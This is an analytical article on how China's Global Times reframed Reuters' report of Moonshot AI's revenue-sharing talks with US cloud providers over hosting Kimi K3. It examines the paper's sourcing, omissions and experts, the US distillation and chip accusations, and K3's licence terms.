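# How Chinese state media presented the US cloud talks over hosting Kimi K3

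## What were the cloud talks, and why were they politically sensitive?

Kimi K3 is a large language model made by Moonshot AI, a company based in Beijing. On August 26, 2026, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating terms for Microsoft, Amazon and Google to run K3 for their own customers and pay Moonshot part of the proceeds. Five weeks earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to build the model. On August 31, Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, argued that the talks exposed a widening gap between Washington's account of Chinese AI and commercial reality. That argument relies on facts about the company, the talks and the accusations that several news reports stated imprecisely.

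### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in April 2023, four years after finishing a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists the Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among its backers and reports that a $2 billion funding round in May valued it at more than $20 billion. By the summer Moonshot was preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and Quartz (2026) reported talks on raising capital at a valuation of as much as $50 billion. A contract with the three largest American clouds would have given Moonshot a new source of foreign revenue to show prospective shareholders.

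Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 US time, which was early on July 17 in China, so reports give both dates. It released the weights on July 27. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run, subject to a licence. Officials and journalists often call such models "open source", as in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

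The launch alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington because K3 came close to the best American models. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall capability. Among outside testers, Arena.ai put K3 first in a test of building web interfaces, while Artificial Analysis rated it slightly lower than Moonshot had, comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and a step below the newest American models of the time.

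K3 was also cheaper than Fable, though expensive by Chinese standards. AI companies usually bill by the token, a unit of text (often a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes. Gordon gives K3's price as $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model. The saving also depends on how many tokens each model uses for a job. Artificial Analysis estimates that an average task cost about $0.94 on K3, roughly a tenth less than the $1.04 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of K3's main American rivals.

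Although anyone may download K3, Moonshot needs Microsoft mostly because of the model's size. K3 uses a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only 16 of the model's 896 specialised parts, or experts. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page puts the number of parameters used for each token at 104 billion. Using so few experts at a time saves a great deal of computation, but it does not save memory in the same way, because the next token may need different experts and an operator who wants quick answers has to keep all of them loaded. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, many times what a single AI chip can hold. Serving many customers at once requires still more chips.

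Few businesses will build that for themselves. They will pay for hosting, in which a cloud company runs the model on its own computers and sells access to it. This is called Model as a Service, and customers usually pay by the token. Large companies also tend to have contracts, security reviews and data with Microsoft's Azure, Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud already. VOA points out that such a customer could use K3 through an American provider without any direct infrastructure relationship with a Chinese company, which may matter more to a cautious legal department than the price.

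Moonshot also had reason to look for hosts because it was short of computers. Within about two days of the launch, demand had nearly reached its capacity, and on July 19 the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said two days later the company had chosen to give up new income rather than let the service get worse for people already paying. Huang also said Moonshot was not installing private copies of the model for clients for the time being. A corporate customer that wanted to use K3 at scale therefore had to rely on Moonshot's crowded machines, run the model itself or find another host.

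### What Reuters reported

Reuters' August 26 story, *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026), is based on accounts from three people familiar with the talks, whom Reuters did not name because the discussions were private. They said Moonshot was seeking a share of up to 30% of the revenue cloud companies earn from K3-related services. They described the talks as early and said there was no certainty of any agreement.

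One of the three listed revenue division, data access and the auditing of token usage as unsettled, so even the headline number was in dispute. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* calls data access the provision most likely to decide the deal, since corporate customers will want to know whether a Chinese company can see any of their prompts or the model's responses. Auditing matters because a revenue share on a service billed by the token depends on an accurate count, and the cloud company would both count the tokens and pay Moonshot based on the result. Moonshot would want some way to check the count, but the more detailed the usage records it receives, the harder it may be to separate the audit from the question of data access.

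Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. The Next Web reported, slightly inaccurately, that all four companies declined. No company had confirmed on the record that the talks existed, and everything known about the terms came from the three sources.

Reuters wrote that a deal could be the first big revenue-sharing pact between a Chinese AI company and a major US cloud. The sources said Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese firm Chinasoft International had announced one in July without disclosing the split. The 30% figure also matched terms that Moonshot had reportedly outlined for other major users of K3, so it looks like a standard opening position and not a price set for the Americans. K3's licence determines whether a cloud company that downloads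 the weights owes Moonshot anything.

Reuters reported in its third paragraph that Chinese models were gaining ground in the United States despite national security concerns in Washington. It added in the next sentence that the talks were taking place despite critical comments about Moonshot from senior officials. Global Times could draw on both points for its claim of a rift.

### The July accusations

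Those critical comments came from two men, in two days of television and social media, and they are not equally specific.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot directly in a post on X on Wednesday, July 22. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable while developing K3. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a second model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. Kratsios wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation and that his objection was to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". He also wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform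 that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

The second charge concerned chips. Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models". The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *White House*). "Likely" applies to what Moonshot did with the chips, and Kratsios did not write that it had trained K3 on them. A company can also access chips without acquiring them, by renting time on a machine in another country, and US rules have restricted renting less effectively than buying. Chiacu, reporting for Reuters the same day, did not make this distinction and wrote that Moonshot had used the acquired chips in Thailand. The passages of the post that news outlets quoted include the statement that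 the government had information but no evidence for either charge.

The suspicion was already months old. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's February claim that Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the State Department named Moonshot in a cable telling its embassies to draw attention to the practice. In July Kratsios went further, claiming with the authority of the White House that Fable in particular had been used to develop K3.

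Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had discussed Chinese models in general a day before Kratsios spoke, in a July 21 interview on Fox Business. According to MeriTalk, which has the fullest quotation, he said the administration supported open-source models but not the theft of intellectual property. If foreign models turned out to involve theft from American companies, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He also said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, presumably meaning telltale traces in their output.

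Bessent then also posted on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table," according to Lawfare. VOA quotes more of the post in Chinese translation. Translated back into English, it makes those measures conditional on "Chinese companies" carrying out covert distillation attacks that amount to theft. Bessent does not name Moonshot in the passages either outlet quotes. VOA dates the post to July 21, but seems to be confusing it with the television interview. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026), published on the evening of July 21, includes only his spoken remarks, and Lawfare presents the post as a companion to Kratsios's, which would place it on July 22 or just after.

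By August Reuters had shortened this to say that Bessent "might add" Moonshot to a trade blacklist. The inference is reasonable given the week in which Bessent was writing, and it has separate support. Schwartz, in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, cites an administration official who said that discussions about putting Moonshot on the Entity List were under way but preliminary. Still, the public threat was against a class of companies, and it was an unnamed official who mentioned Moonshot.

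The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, so Bessent cannot add companies to it himself. Anyone supplying a listed company with US-controlled goods or technology needs a licence. A listing would have made it harder for Moonshot to obtain chips. By itself it would not have barred Microsoft from running K3 or paying for it, though passing technology back to Moonshot as part of a deal could have needed a licence. The Treasury's own financial sanctions can go much further and stop Americans from doing business with a company at all. Bessent had mentioned both measures together, so the cloud companies had two quite different risks to weigh. The threat of a listing also came at an odd time, because the list had gained no new names since October 2025, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

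Diplomatic timing made the cloud talks more sensitive. Asia Times reported in July that American and Chinese officials would hold talks on AI in September, ahead of a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump in the United States on September 24. News of the cloud negotiations broke four weeks before that date. A contract would have needed Beijing's tolerance as well as Washington's, and Semafor reported in July that the Chinese government was considering limits on foreign access to some of the country's leading AI technology.

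### What Moonshot denied

Reuters reported in August that Moonshot had rejected suggestions that distillation explained K3's performance, citing the Chinese financial newspaper National Business Daily. In the original article, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (roughly, "Kimi K3 takes off, Moonshot responds to the controversy"), Li Yutong (2026) quotes Huang Zhenxin, who met reporters at Moonshot's Beijing offices on July 21. Huang said that K3's gains came from original changes to its underlying architecture and that the model was not a distilled copy of an existing one.

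The newspaper put the article online at 12:35 a.m. on July 22 in Beijing, which was midday on July 21 in Washington, before Kratsios had posted. Huang was answering rumours that K3 was a distilled model and could not have been answering the White House. In Li's account, Huang does not discuss GB300s or Thailand, so The Next Web's later statement that Moonshot denies both the distillation and illegal-chip allegations goes beyond what Huang said that day. When Reuters asked Moonshot about Kratsios's post on July 22, the company did not immediately respond. China's Commerce Ministry later rejected the distillation charge.

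The denial also doesn't rule out that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's answers. Huang credited three techniques: an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) called Moon Clip, which he said gets the effect of 40 trillion tokens of training data out of 20 trillion; a form of attention that handles very long texts better; and a way of passing information between the model's layers that makes it 25% more efficient to run. All three could be real and original even if the accusation is true, because they concern how well a model learns from its data and the accusation is about where some of that data came from. Asia Times hid this difference by describing Moon Clip as a filter that blocks any externally derived content. Such a filter would directly rebut the accusation, but nothing in Li's article supports that description.

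Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, publicly attacked K3, arguing that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier research. According to Li, Ball also conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. This concession from a critic counts against the idea that K3 is merely a copy, but it is compatible with Kratsios's narrower charge that Moonshot used distillation in developing it.

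### Global Times

Global Times belongs to People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. People's Daily started it in Chinese in 1993 to cover world affairs and added an English edition in 2009. Both are state media, meaning that the Chinese state or the party owns or runs them. People's Daily gives the party's position in formal language, and officials read it closely for changes of wording. Global Times is a nationalist tabloid, often combative in tone, with more freedom to mock, speculate and provoke. Its articles show fairly well which arguments the party is happy to see circulate, but they are a poor guide to the government's exact policy.

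The English edition of Global Times has its own staff and stories rather than just translating the Chinese edition. It writes for foreign diplomats, journalists and businesspeople, and for readers abroad who come across its articles on social media. In 2020, the US State Department designated Global Times and People's Daily as foreign missions because it considered them effectively controlled by the Chinese government.

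China also has commercial media, which depend on readers and advertising for income but are still subject to censorship. Their reporters have more reason to care whether Moonshot will get its 30%. The Reuters story appealed to an English-language party tabloid because it showed America's largest technology companies bargaining with a firm that their own government had accused of theft. An editor can build a case on that without inventing anything, through framing, which means choosing and arranging true facts so that the story supports one interpretation.

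## What did Global Times say, and whom did it quote?

*US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (Global Times, 2026) takes all its facts about the negotiations from the Reuters story published five days earlier. Global Times added commentary and interviews with two Chinese experts. It reported no developments in the talks after August 26 and did not mention contacting Moonshot or any of the cloud companies.

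People's Daily Online, the website of Global Times' parent, posted the full text at 8:55 a.m. on September 1, crediting Global Times and naming no reporter. The text says Bessent's threat and Moonshot's denial, both from July, happened "last month", which was wrong by September 1 but would fit a text finished in August. This is weak evidence of the date, since Reuters used the same words on August 26 and Global Times may have copied them.

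Global Times signs some of its coverage of Moonshot. Zhang (2026) reported the July launch in *Moonshot AI releases 'world's largest open-source model' Kimi K3* and quoted a company representative, who compared a model's parameters to neural connections in the human brain. The August article again has a photograph from Moonshot, but the company's only words in it are the July denial, which Global Times took from Reuters.

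Of the article's 21 short paragraphs, 13 give opinions from experts, analysts and the Foreign Ministry. Six of these present the views of Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, and two present those of Liu Gang, an economist at an AI strategy institute in Tianjin. Three attribute opinions to unnamed experts or analysts, and two summarise remarks by a Foreign Ministry spokesperson. Of the other eight paragraphs, six retell Reuters' reporting, one covers an appeal by American start-ups, and one is a linking sentence about a "worsening US crackdown".

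### What Global Times kept

Global Times repeated much of the Reuters material nearly word for word. Its opening sentence describes the same companies and the same kind of agreement, and it also calls the model "blockbuster". Reuters had used that adjective first, so it is not necessarily a sign of the party newspaper's own enthusiasm for a Chinese product. Global Times also repeats the 30% figure, the test results from Arena.ai and Artificial Analysis, and the list of unresolved issues, with credit to Reuters.

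Global Times also included the facts least convenient for its argument. It said in its third paragraph that the talks were at an early stage and might come to nothing, a warning Reuters gave in its sixth. It also reported that US officials had accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable and of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips, and that Bessent had talked of a trade blacklist.

Global Times also repeated two weaknesses of the Reuters story. It used the version of Bessent's threat that names Moonshot, and it placed Moonshot's earlier denial straight after the accusations, as if the company had been answering the White House.

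### What it reworded

Global Times made its most important change to the third paragraph of the Reuters story. Reuters wrote that the discussions "highlight" how Chinese models, often far cheaper than Western ones, were gaining ground in the United States despite national security concerns that had led Washington to ban exports of AI chips to China. Global Times used a similarly structured sentence in its second paragraph, saying that the talks come despite "persistent US political pressure" and underscore "a widening rift between Washington's narrowing AI-control narrative and industrial realities".

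Reuters had presented commercial demand and official worry as two facts in tension, without taking a side. Global Times took a side by calling the worry a "narrative" and contrasting it with "realities". It also attributed its version to "Chinese experts", whereas the Reuters observation was the reporters' own.

The rest of the Global Times article also leaves out the security concerns. It never uses the word "security" or mentions the chip export bans, although the accusation about Nvidia chips makes little sense without them. Reuters readers learn Washington's stated reason for restricting Chinese AI, but the only reason Global Times gives is the protection of American companies' profits.

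"Narrowing AI-control narrative" is also hard to understand. It could mean that the official account is becoming more restrictive, more limited in scope, or less widely believed. A Spanish version on another Chinese state website rendered it as a discourse that was increasingly restrictive about controlling AI.

Global Times also placed the accusations later, in its fifteenth paragraph. Reuters reported them in the eighth of 20 paragraphs, after mentioning officials' criticism in the third. The next six paragraphs in Global Times are all objections to the accusations or the threatened sanctions: Moonshot's denial, the analysts' attack on American motives, the start-ups' appeal, a quotation from Tian, and two paragraphs of Foreign Ministry remarks. Global Times summarizes what American officials said in one paragraph and quotes none of them.

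### Two headlines

Global Times said in its headline that "US cloud giants" were in talks to host Kimi K3, "exposing rift between Washington narrative and market reality", and ended the headline by citing "experts". Reuters' headline said Moonshot was "in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing" and ended with "sources say".

In the Reuters headline, a Chinese start-up wants a share of revenue, while in the Global Times headline, America's largest technology companies want a Chinese model and the money is a detail of the terms. Both descriptions are accurate because each gives one side of the negotiation. Neither story includes facts that show who approached whom. The body of the Global Times article is closer to Reuters than its headline is. Its first sentence also begins with Moonshot, and its third paragraph describes Moonshot as "seeking" the 30%.

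The change of attribution matters more. Reuters relied on three people who knew about the talks. Global Times ended its headline with "experts", attributing both the news of the talks and the interpretation of them to the experts, who were a source only for the interpretation. The verb "expose" also implies that the rift already existed and that the experts were only pointing it out.

### What it left out

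Global Times made some cuts that look harmless when it rewrote the Reuters article, dropping an explanation of what a token is and a line about Yang Zhilin's training at Carnegie Mellon. The two articles have almost the same number of paragraphs, so space was not the main constraint.

The most serious omission is that the companies had not commented on the talks. Reuters had reported this, along with how many sources it had and why they stayed anonymous, but Global Times wrote only "citing sources". Its readers therefore could not tell that no party had confirmed the talks, which they needed to know to judge the article's interpretation of what the cloud companies' willingness to negotiate proves.

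Global Times also cut the passage explaining why Moonshot would want such a deal. Reuters had written that companies adopt models like K3 mainly through the major clouds, and that few customers were likely to run it themselves. Without this passage, and under a headline that presents the Americans as pursuing the deal, Moonshot looks less dependent on the clouds than it was. The article restores part of the point later, when Tian describes the American platforms as mature sales channels for corporate customers. But Tian presents them as an opportunity, and the article still omits the difficulty of running K3 any other way.

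Global Times also left out two smaller details: Moonshot's similar terms for other major users, and the agreements Moonshot had already signed with smaller platforms. Omitting them makes the talks look more exceptional, because a reader could think the revenue share was something K3 had earned from Microsoft, Amazon and Google in particular.

Global Times also left out business interests that Reuters had listed: Moonshot's planned share sale, Alibaba's backing of Moonshot, and Alibaba's own search for revenue-sharing agreements for a new model. Several Chinese companies therefore have a reason to welcome talk of American demand. One of the article's two experts had worked for Alibaba's cloud business.

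### Who makes each judgement

Global Times states opinions as its own in its editorials. One from July, *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026), treats K3 as evidence of a "Chinese approach" distinct from the West's "more closed pathways". It also describes China's technological catch-up as belonging to the world as well as to China. The August piece takes the form of a news report, which has to attribute most judgements to someone else. Its attributions vary a good deal in quality.

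| Judgement | Who makes it in the article |
|---|---|
| The talks underscore a widening rift between Washington and industry | "Experts" in the headline and "Chinese experts" in the second paragraph |
| K3 performs about as well as the best closed American models | Tian |
| The clouds' willingness to share revenue proves that K3 is irreplaceable | Apparently Liu, though the sentence itself has no attribution |
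| A deal would have "profound and far-reaching value" for both countries' industries | Unnamed "analysts" |
| The US crackdown on Chinese AI is getting worse | Global Times |
| The US accusations are groundless and protect an American monopoly | Unnamed "analysts", introduced by "it is widely acknowledged" |
| Many American companies oppose the threat of sanctions | Global Times, with a credit to US media for the start-ups' appeal |

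Global Times attributes the claim of a rift to "experts", but only one of the two people it names as experts, Tian, makes it, in a single quotation near the end: "This highlights a clear rift between political narratives and industrial rationality". The newspaper reports Liu's comments on K3's quality, price and openness, but none about Washington or a rift. Other experts may have told it the same thing as Tian, but it does not name them.

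It is also unclear what Tian meant by "this". The quotation directly follows the paragraph on the American start-ups that asked their government not to cut off Chinese models. In that position, it describes a disagreement between those start-ups and Washington and has no direct connection with the cloud talks. Tian may have been discussing the talks in the interview, and an editor may then have moved the sentence. But according to the headline, the talks exposed the rift, and the only quotation from a named person that could support that claim appears to be about the start-ups' disagreement with Washington.

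The wording also differs between the quotation and the headline. Tian contrasts political narratives with industrial "rationality", which amounts to an opinion that companies are behaving more sensibly than the government. The second paragraph has industrial "realities" instead, and the headline has "market reality". Both are harder for a reader to dispute because they present the opinion as a fact.

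The passage on the accusations has the weakest sourcing in the article. Global Times says it is "widely acknowledged" that the "groundless accusations" are meant to protect the high prices of American closed-source AI companies (those that don't release their models' weights), provide public and legal grounds for restrictions, and preserve an American monopoly. It attributes this to "analysts" but names none, and it doesn't say who acknowledges it. The article calls the accusations groundless, but nobody in it argues that they are false.

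Moonshot's denial could have filled only part of the gap, because it did not address the charge about Nvidia chips. The unnamed analysts went further than Moonshot by dismissing both charges as "groundless accusations".

Global Times interviewed nobody who objected to the deal. It could have found objections from Anthropic, an export-control specialist or a corporate customer worried about its data, as well as from someone in China who doubted that Beijing should let American platforms offer a leading model. The difficulties Tian mentions are all practical ones that the negotiators might solve.

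Reuters quoted no named critic of the deal either, relying entirely on anonymous sources, unnamed analysts and public statements. But it drew a weaker conclusion, so it had less need to quote opponents. Global Times declared a rift between Washington and the market in its headline, and should have quoted someone who could speak for Washington's side.

Other outlets could slant the same Reuters facts the opposite way. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), an English version of a report by VOA's Chinese service, raises the worry that American technology companies would give distribution, computing power and income to a Chinese firm under official scrutiny. VOA and Global Times each quoted people whose views suited their owners, but VOA's version quotes Kratsios and Bessent directly and at length, so readers can at least see what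 the officials had written.

### The repost and the Spanish translation

People's Daily Online's repost of the article looks like routine sharing within one newspaper group. The site had put up the July editorial on K3 in the same way, at 8:37 in the morning and under a Global Times credit. The repost probably doesn't mean that the party's most authoritative newspaper endorsed the argument. CSIS rates the Chinese edition of Global Times as less authoritative than its parent, and the credit line keeps that difference visible. The repost gave the article more readers abroad but did not make it a statement of party policy.

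On the same day, the Spanish edition of China.org.cn, a state-run news portal, published a full translation, *Los gigantes estadounidenses de la nube negocian alojar el Kimi K3* (2026). The page credits the portal itself as the source and mentions Global Times only as the newspaper Tian and Liu had spoken to. The headline still presents the US cloud companies as the ones negotiating, but omits the rift. In a line below it, experts point out that the market's concern for value for money conflicts with Washington's restrictions on AI. The body still includes remarks about the rift from both the unnamed experts and Tian.

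The portal filed the translation under Opinion, arguably a more accurate label than the original's news format. In the English version, Tian imagines K3 entering the American market as a "rule-setter". The translator softened this to "referente", Spanish for a benchmark or point of reference, but kept the "groundless" passage intact.

### Tian Feng

Global Times introduces Tian as the former dean of SenseTime's Intelligence Industry Research Institute and does not mention what he does now. According to *Mr. Feng TIAN*, a Chinese University of Hong Kong conference biography from his time at SenseTime, he was the founding dean of that institute and, before or alongside that, of the Aliyun Research Institute. Aliyun is the Chinese name of Alibaba Cloud. The biography credits him with 11 books, including *Cloud Strategy*.

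Tian is therefore well placed to comment on how cloud companies work, but he has also worked for the cloud arm of Alibaba, which has invested in Moonshot and wants revenue-sharing deals of its own. The biography does not show that he still has a financial interest in Alibaba, and a former job is not in itself a conflict of interest. Global Times did not tell its readers about Alibaba's stake or Tian's former job at the company.

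The same biography lists several ties to the state. Tian belonged to a research group of the Ministry of Science and Technology and served as an expert for a think tank of Xinhua, the state news agency, and for an AI research institute of People's Daily Online, which reposted the article. The biography is undated, so he may since have given up some of these roles. He had also been a guest of state media for years. In April 2021, *SenseTime* (2021), from China's state-run international television network CGTN, reported his view that AI had played a key part in diagnosing COVID-19.

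The article does not mention the US measures against SenseTime, which made its name in face recognition. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List, alleging that it was implicated in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and in December 2021 the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it. SenseTime rejected the accusations. In July 2026 Bessent threatened Chinese AI companies with measures from the same two departments. When Tian spoke to CGTN, he represented a company already on the Entity List, to which Moonshot might be added.

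That experience could make him a more useful source, but also a less neutral one. Having run a research institute inside a listed company, he would know what a listing does to suppliers, customers and staff, and Global Times could have asked him about it. He might also naturally resent such measures. SenseTime has a commercial interest in the outcome too, because it develops AI models. Zhang lists it among the companies that brought their latest large models to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. SenseTime competes with Moonshot, but it would benefit if American cloud companies got used to selling Chinese models.

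### Liu Gang

Liu is chief economist of the Chinese Institute of New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. UNIDO's *Liu Gang*, a profile on a United Nations Industrial Development Organization website, also lists him as director of the Institute of Economics at Nankai University in Tianjin, where he has been a professor since 2005. He studies the digital economy and the AI industry. He is not a computer scientist, but most of what Global Times attributes to him is about business.

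His institute has formal ties to the state. The Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Tianjin city government founded it in 2017 at the World Intelligence Congress, the city's annual AI event. The academy's president and party secretary and Tianjin's mayor and party secretary signed the agreement. According to the profile, the institute carries out major strategic consulting projects led by senior members of the academy, and aims to work with governments at all levels and advise on policy. "Think tank" is a fair description as long as readers know that the institute's founders are part of the government it advises.

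Liu has also spent years measuring and describing the industry's progress for an official audience. UNIDO's *Artificial intelligence industry research and policy analysis* lists his reports for the Tianjin congress, which cover 2018 to 2024 and include an index of how competitive China's regions are in AI. Global Times has quoted him at that event before, in *China's AI applications see faster integration with real economy* (2022). He called the Chinese AI industry "mission-driven", with uses in poverty relief, the fight against COVID-19 and the country's climate goals, and said that China was becoming a global technology power at an accelerating pace.

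Global Times went to an economist whose optimism about Chinese AI it had already printed, though that doesn't make Liu wrong about K3. It gave his full title, but a foreign reader could not tell from "Chinese Institute" that a city government had helped to found the institute.

### What they claimed

Global Times does not claim that either man had inside knowledge of the talks, and nothing it attributes to them suggests that they did. Tian mentions data management and the rules for measuring tokens as remaining difficulties. Reuters' source had listed both as unresolved, along with the revenue split. The article places Tian's remark immediately before the Reuters list, so the remark reads like independent confirmation, but he could have taken all of it from the published Reuters story.

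Liu's closest connection to Moonshot is weak. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* records a panel discussion whose speakers included Gong Ke, the executive director of Liu's institute, and Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president. Their joint appearance is not evidence that Liu knew anything about a confidential negotiation. Both men Global Times quoted were commenting on a news report as outsiders, which experts ordinarily do, but the newspaper should have made that clear.

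Global Times put only two of Tian's statements in quotation marks and none of Liu's, so most of their claims are in the newspaper's wording.

Tian made these claims:

- Revenue sharing gives the two sides a common long-term interest and turns cloud companies from buyers into stable partners, which a one-time licensing deal does not.
- A deal would be the first time a Chinese large language model had entered mainstream American commercial channels as a "rule-setter".
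- It would also be the first time the American market had voted, through actual purchases, on what Chinese models offer for their price.
- K3's performance leads the industry and is comparable to that of the top closed American models.
- The American platforms would give Moonshot a mature and legally compliant way to reach corporate customers, a steady income and a precedent for other Chinese companies expanding abroad.
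- K3's performance and low cost would help the American clouds keep corporate customers and make better use of their servers.
- Data management and the measurement of tokens still require complicated negotiations.
- A rift between political narratives and industrial rationality is widening as companies make real purchases.

Liu's claims, as the newspaper reports them, are fewer and more emphatic:

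- The three American clouds have extremely strict standards for the AI models they accept.
- Their willingness to discuss sharing revenue, when they could simply buy, proves that K3 has "irreplaceable value".
- K3's cost advantage suits American companies that watch their spending.
- Its open-source character and its place in the tools and communities of developers around the world make it more attractive abroad.

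## Do the experts' claims about the deal hold up?

Part of the deal seems to have gone through. On September 21, 2026, three weeks after Global Times published its article, two Chinese business outlets reported that Amazon had added K3 to Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to AI models. TMTPost's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (roughly, "Amazon announces Kimi K3 access, Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect") says Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model. Lü Qian's (2026) article for the financial news outlet Yicai, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, says the same in almost identical words, so both probably relied on one source. Neither article gives Moonshot's percentage or quotes anyone at either company.

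It is less clear whether Microsoft and Google have signed. Both reports said Moonshot was still working on revenue sharing with several unnamed overseas clouds. TMTPost also called this the first time a Chinese company had supplied the world's three biggest clouds on such terms. The wording suggests all three had signed, but Amazon is the only American company TMTPost names. As of December 5, 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that Microsoft or Google has signed a revenue-sharing deal for K3.

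Tian and Liu commented before any of this happened, and Tian's largest claim began with "if the talks succeed". The talks with Amazon apparently did succeed.

### A Chinese "rule-setter"

Tian told Global Times that a deal would be the first time a Chinese model "enters mainstream US commercial channels as a rule-setter". Tian said it would also be the first time American buyers had judged the value for money of Chinese models "through real procurement".

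The second half of this is wrong. American companies had been able to buy Chinese models from a major US cloud for 17 months. Amazon began hosting DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*. SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds fully managed AI models* (2025) reported that Amazon added DeepSeek's next model and Alibaba's Qwen3 that September. The first Moonshot model followed in December, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) listed Kimi K2 Thinking along with models from Alibaba and another Chinese developer, MiniMax. Two months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced Kimi K2.5 and five other models, all six of them Chinese.

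The evidence for Google is weaker. LLM Reference, a site that compares model prices, lists the original Kimi K2 on Google's Vertex AI at the same price as on Bedrock.

K3 itself had also reached American clouds before Reuters reported the talks. On July 30, three days after Moonshot released the weights, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Azure customers could use K3 on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, through an American company called Fireworks AI. Amazon's customers could rent machines and run K3 on them, though this took real engineering work. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a repost of an AWS guide from August, explains two ways of doing so. In *Open-Weight Frontier Models on AWS*, a reference on an AWS staff site, ramiroez (2026) warned on August 12 that customers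 could not load K3 through Bedrock's tool for importing their own models, because the tool did not support K3's architecture.

Moonshot and Amazon were already partners, too. IT168's July 10 promotional article, *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) (roughly, "Moonshot's Kimi expands its global business with AWS"), says Moonshot was selling through AWS's marketplace and that Bedrock would keep adding newer Kimi models. The two companies also planned joint products for finance, healthcare and manufacturing. So K3's arrival on Bedrock in September extended a partnership that both companies had advertised before K3 existed.

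Tian has a better case for the last term, "rule-setter". DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, so Amazon could sell access to it without paying DeepSeek anything. Moonshot released Kimi K2 on nearly the same terms, adding only that a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (Willison, 2026). A cloud company could still download the model, sell access to it and keep all the revenue.

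K3's licence keeps the naming condition and adds a much more expensive one. Moonshot AI still lets most people download, modify and sell the model without paying a fee. The exception concerns Model as a Service businesses, which the licence defines as those that give other people access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any of its affiliates runs such a business and the group's combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

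The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not only what it earns from K3 or AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google each take in $20 million in less than an hour. The technology blog Interconnected calls the figure "comically low" and points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The phrase "any commercial purpose" is also broad. Microsoft sells access to models, so on a literal reading it would need Moonshot's agreement even to build K3 into one of its own office products, which the licence does not count as Model as a Service.

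The requirement has several exceptions. A company of any size may use K3 internally for free if nobody outside the company can access the model or its output. Passing customers' requests on to a model that someone else hosts does not count as Model as a Service. The licence also exempts anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot's "certified inference partners" (approved hosts). One of these exceptions may explain how Microsoft could offer K3 in July while still negotiating in August. Fireworks, as the host, would then have needed the agreement, and it may be among the smaller platforms that Reuters' sources said had already signed.

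Moonshot did write a rule, and Amazon has apparently accepted some version of it. An American cloud company paying a Chinese developer for an open-weight model would be new. It matters to Moonshot because it wasn't automatically paid when other companies sold its earlier models.

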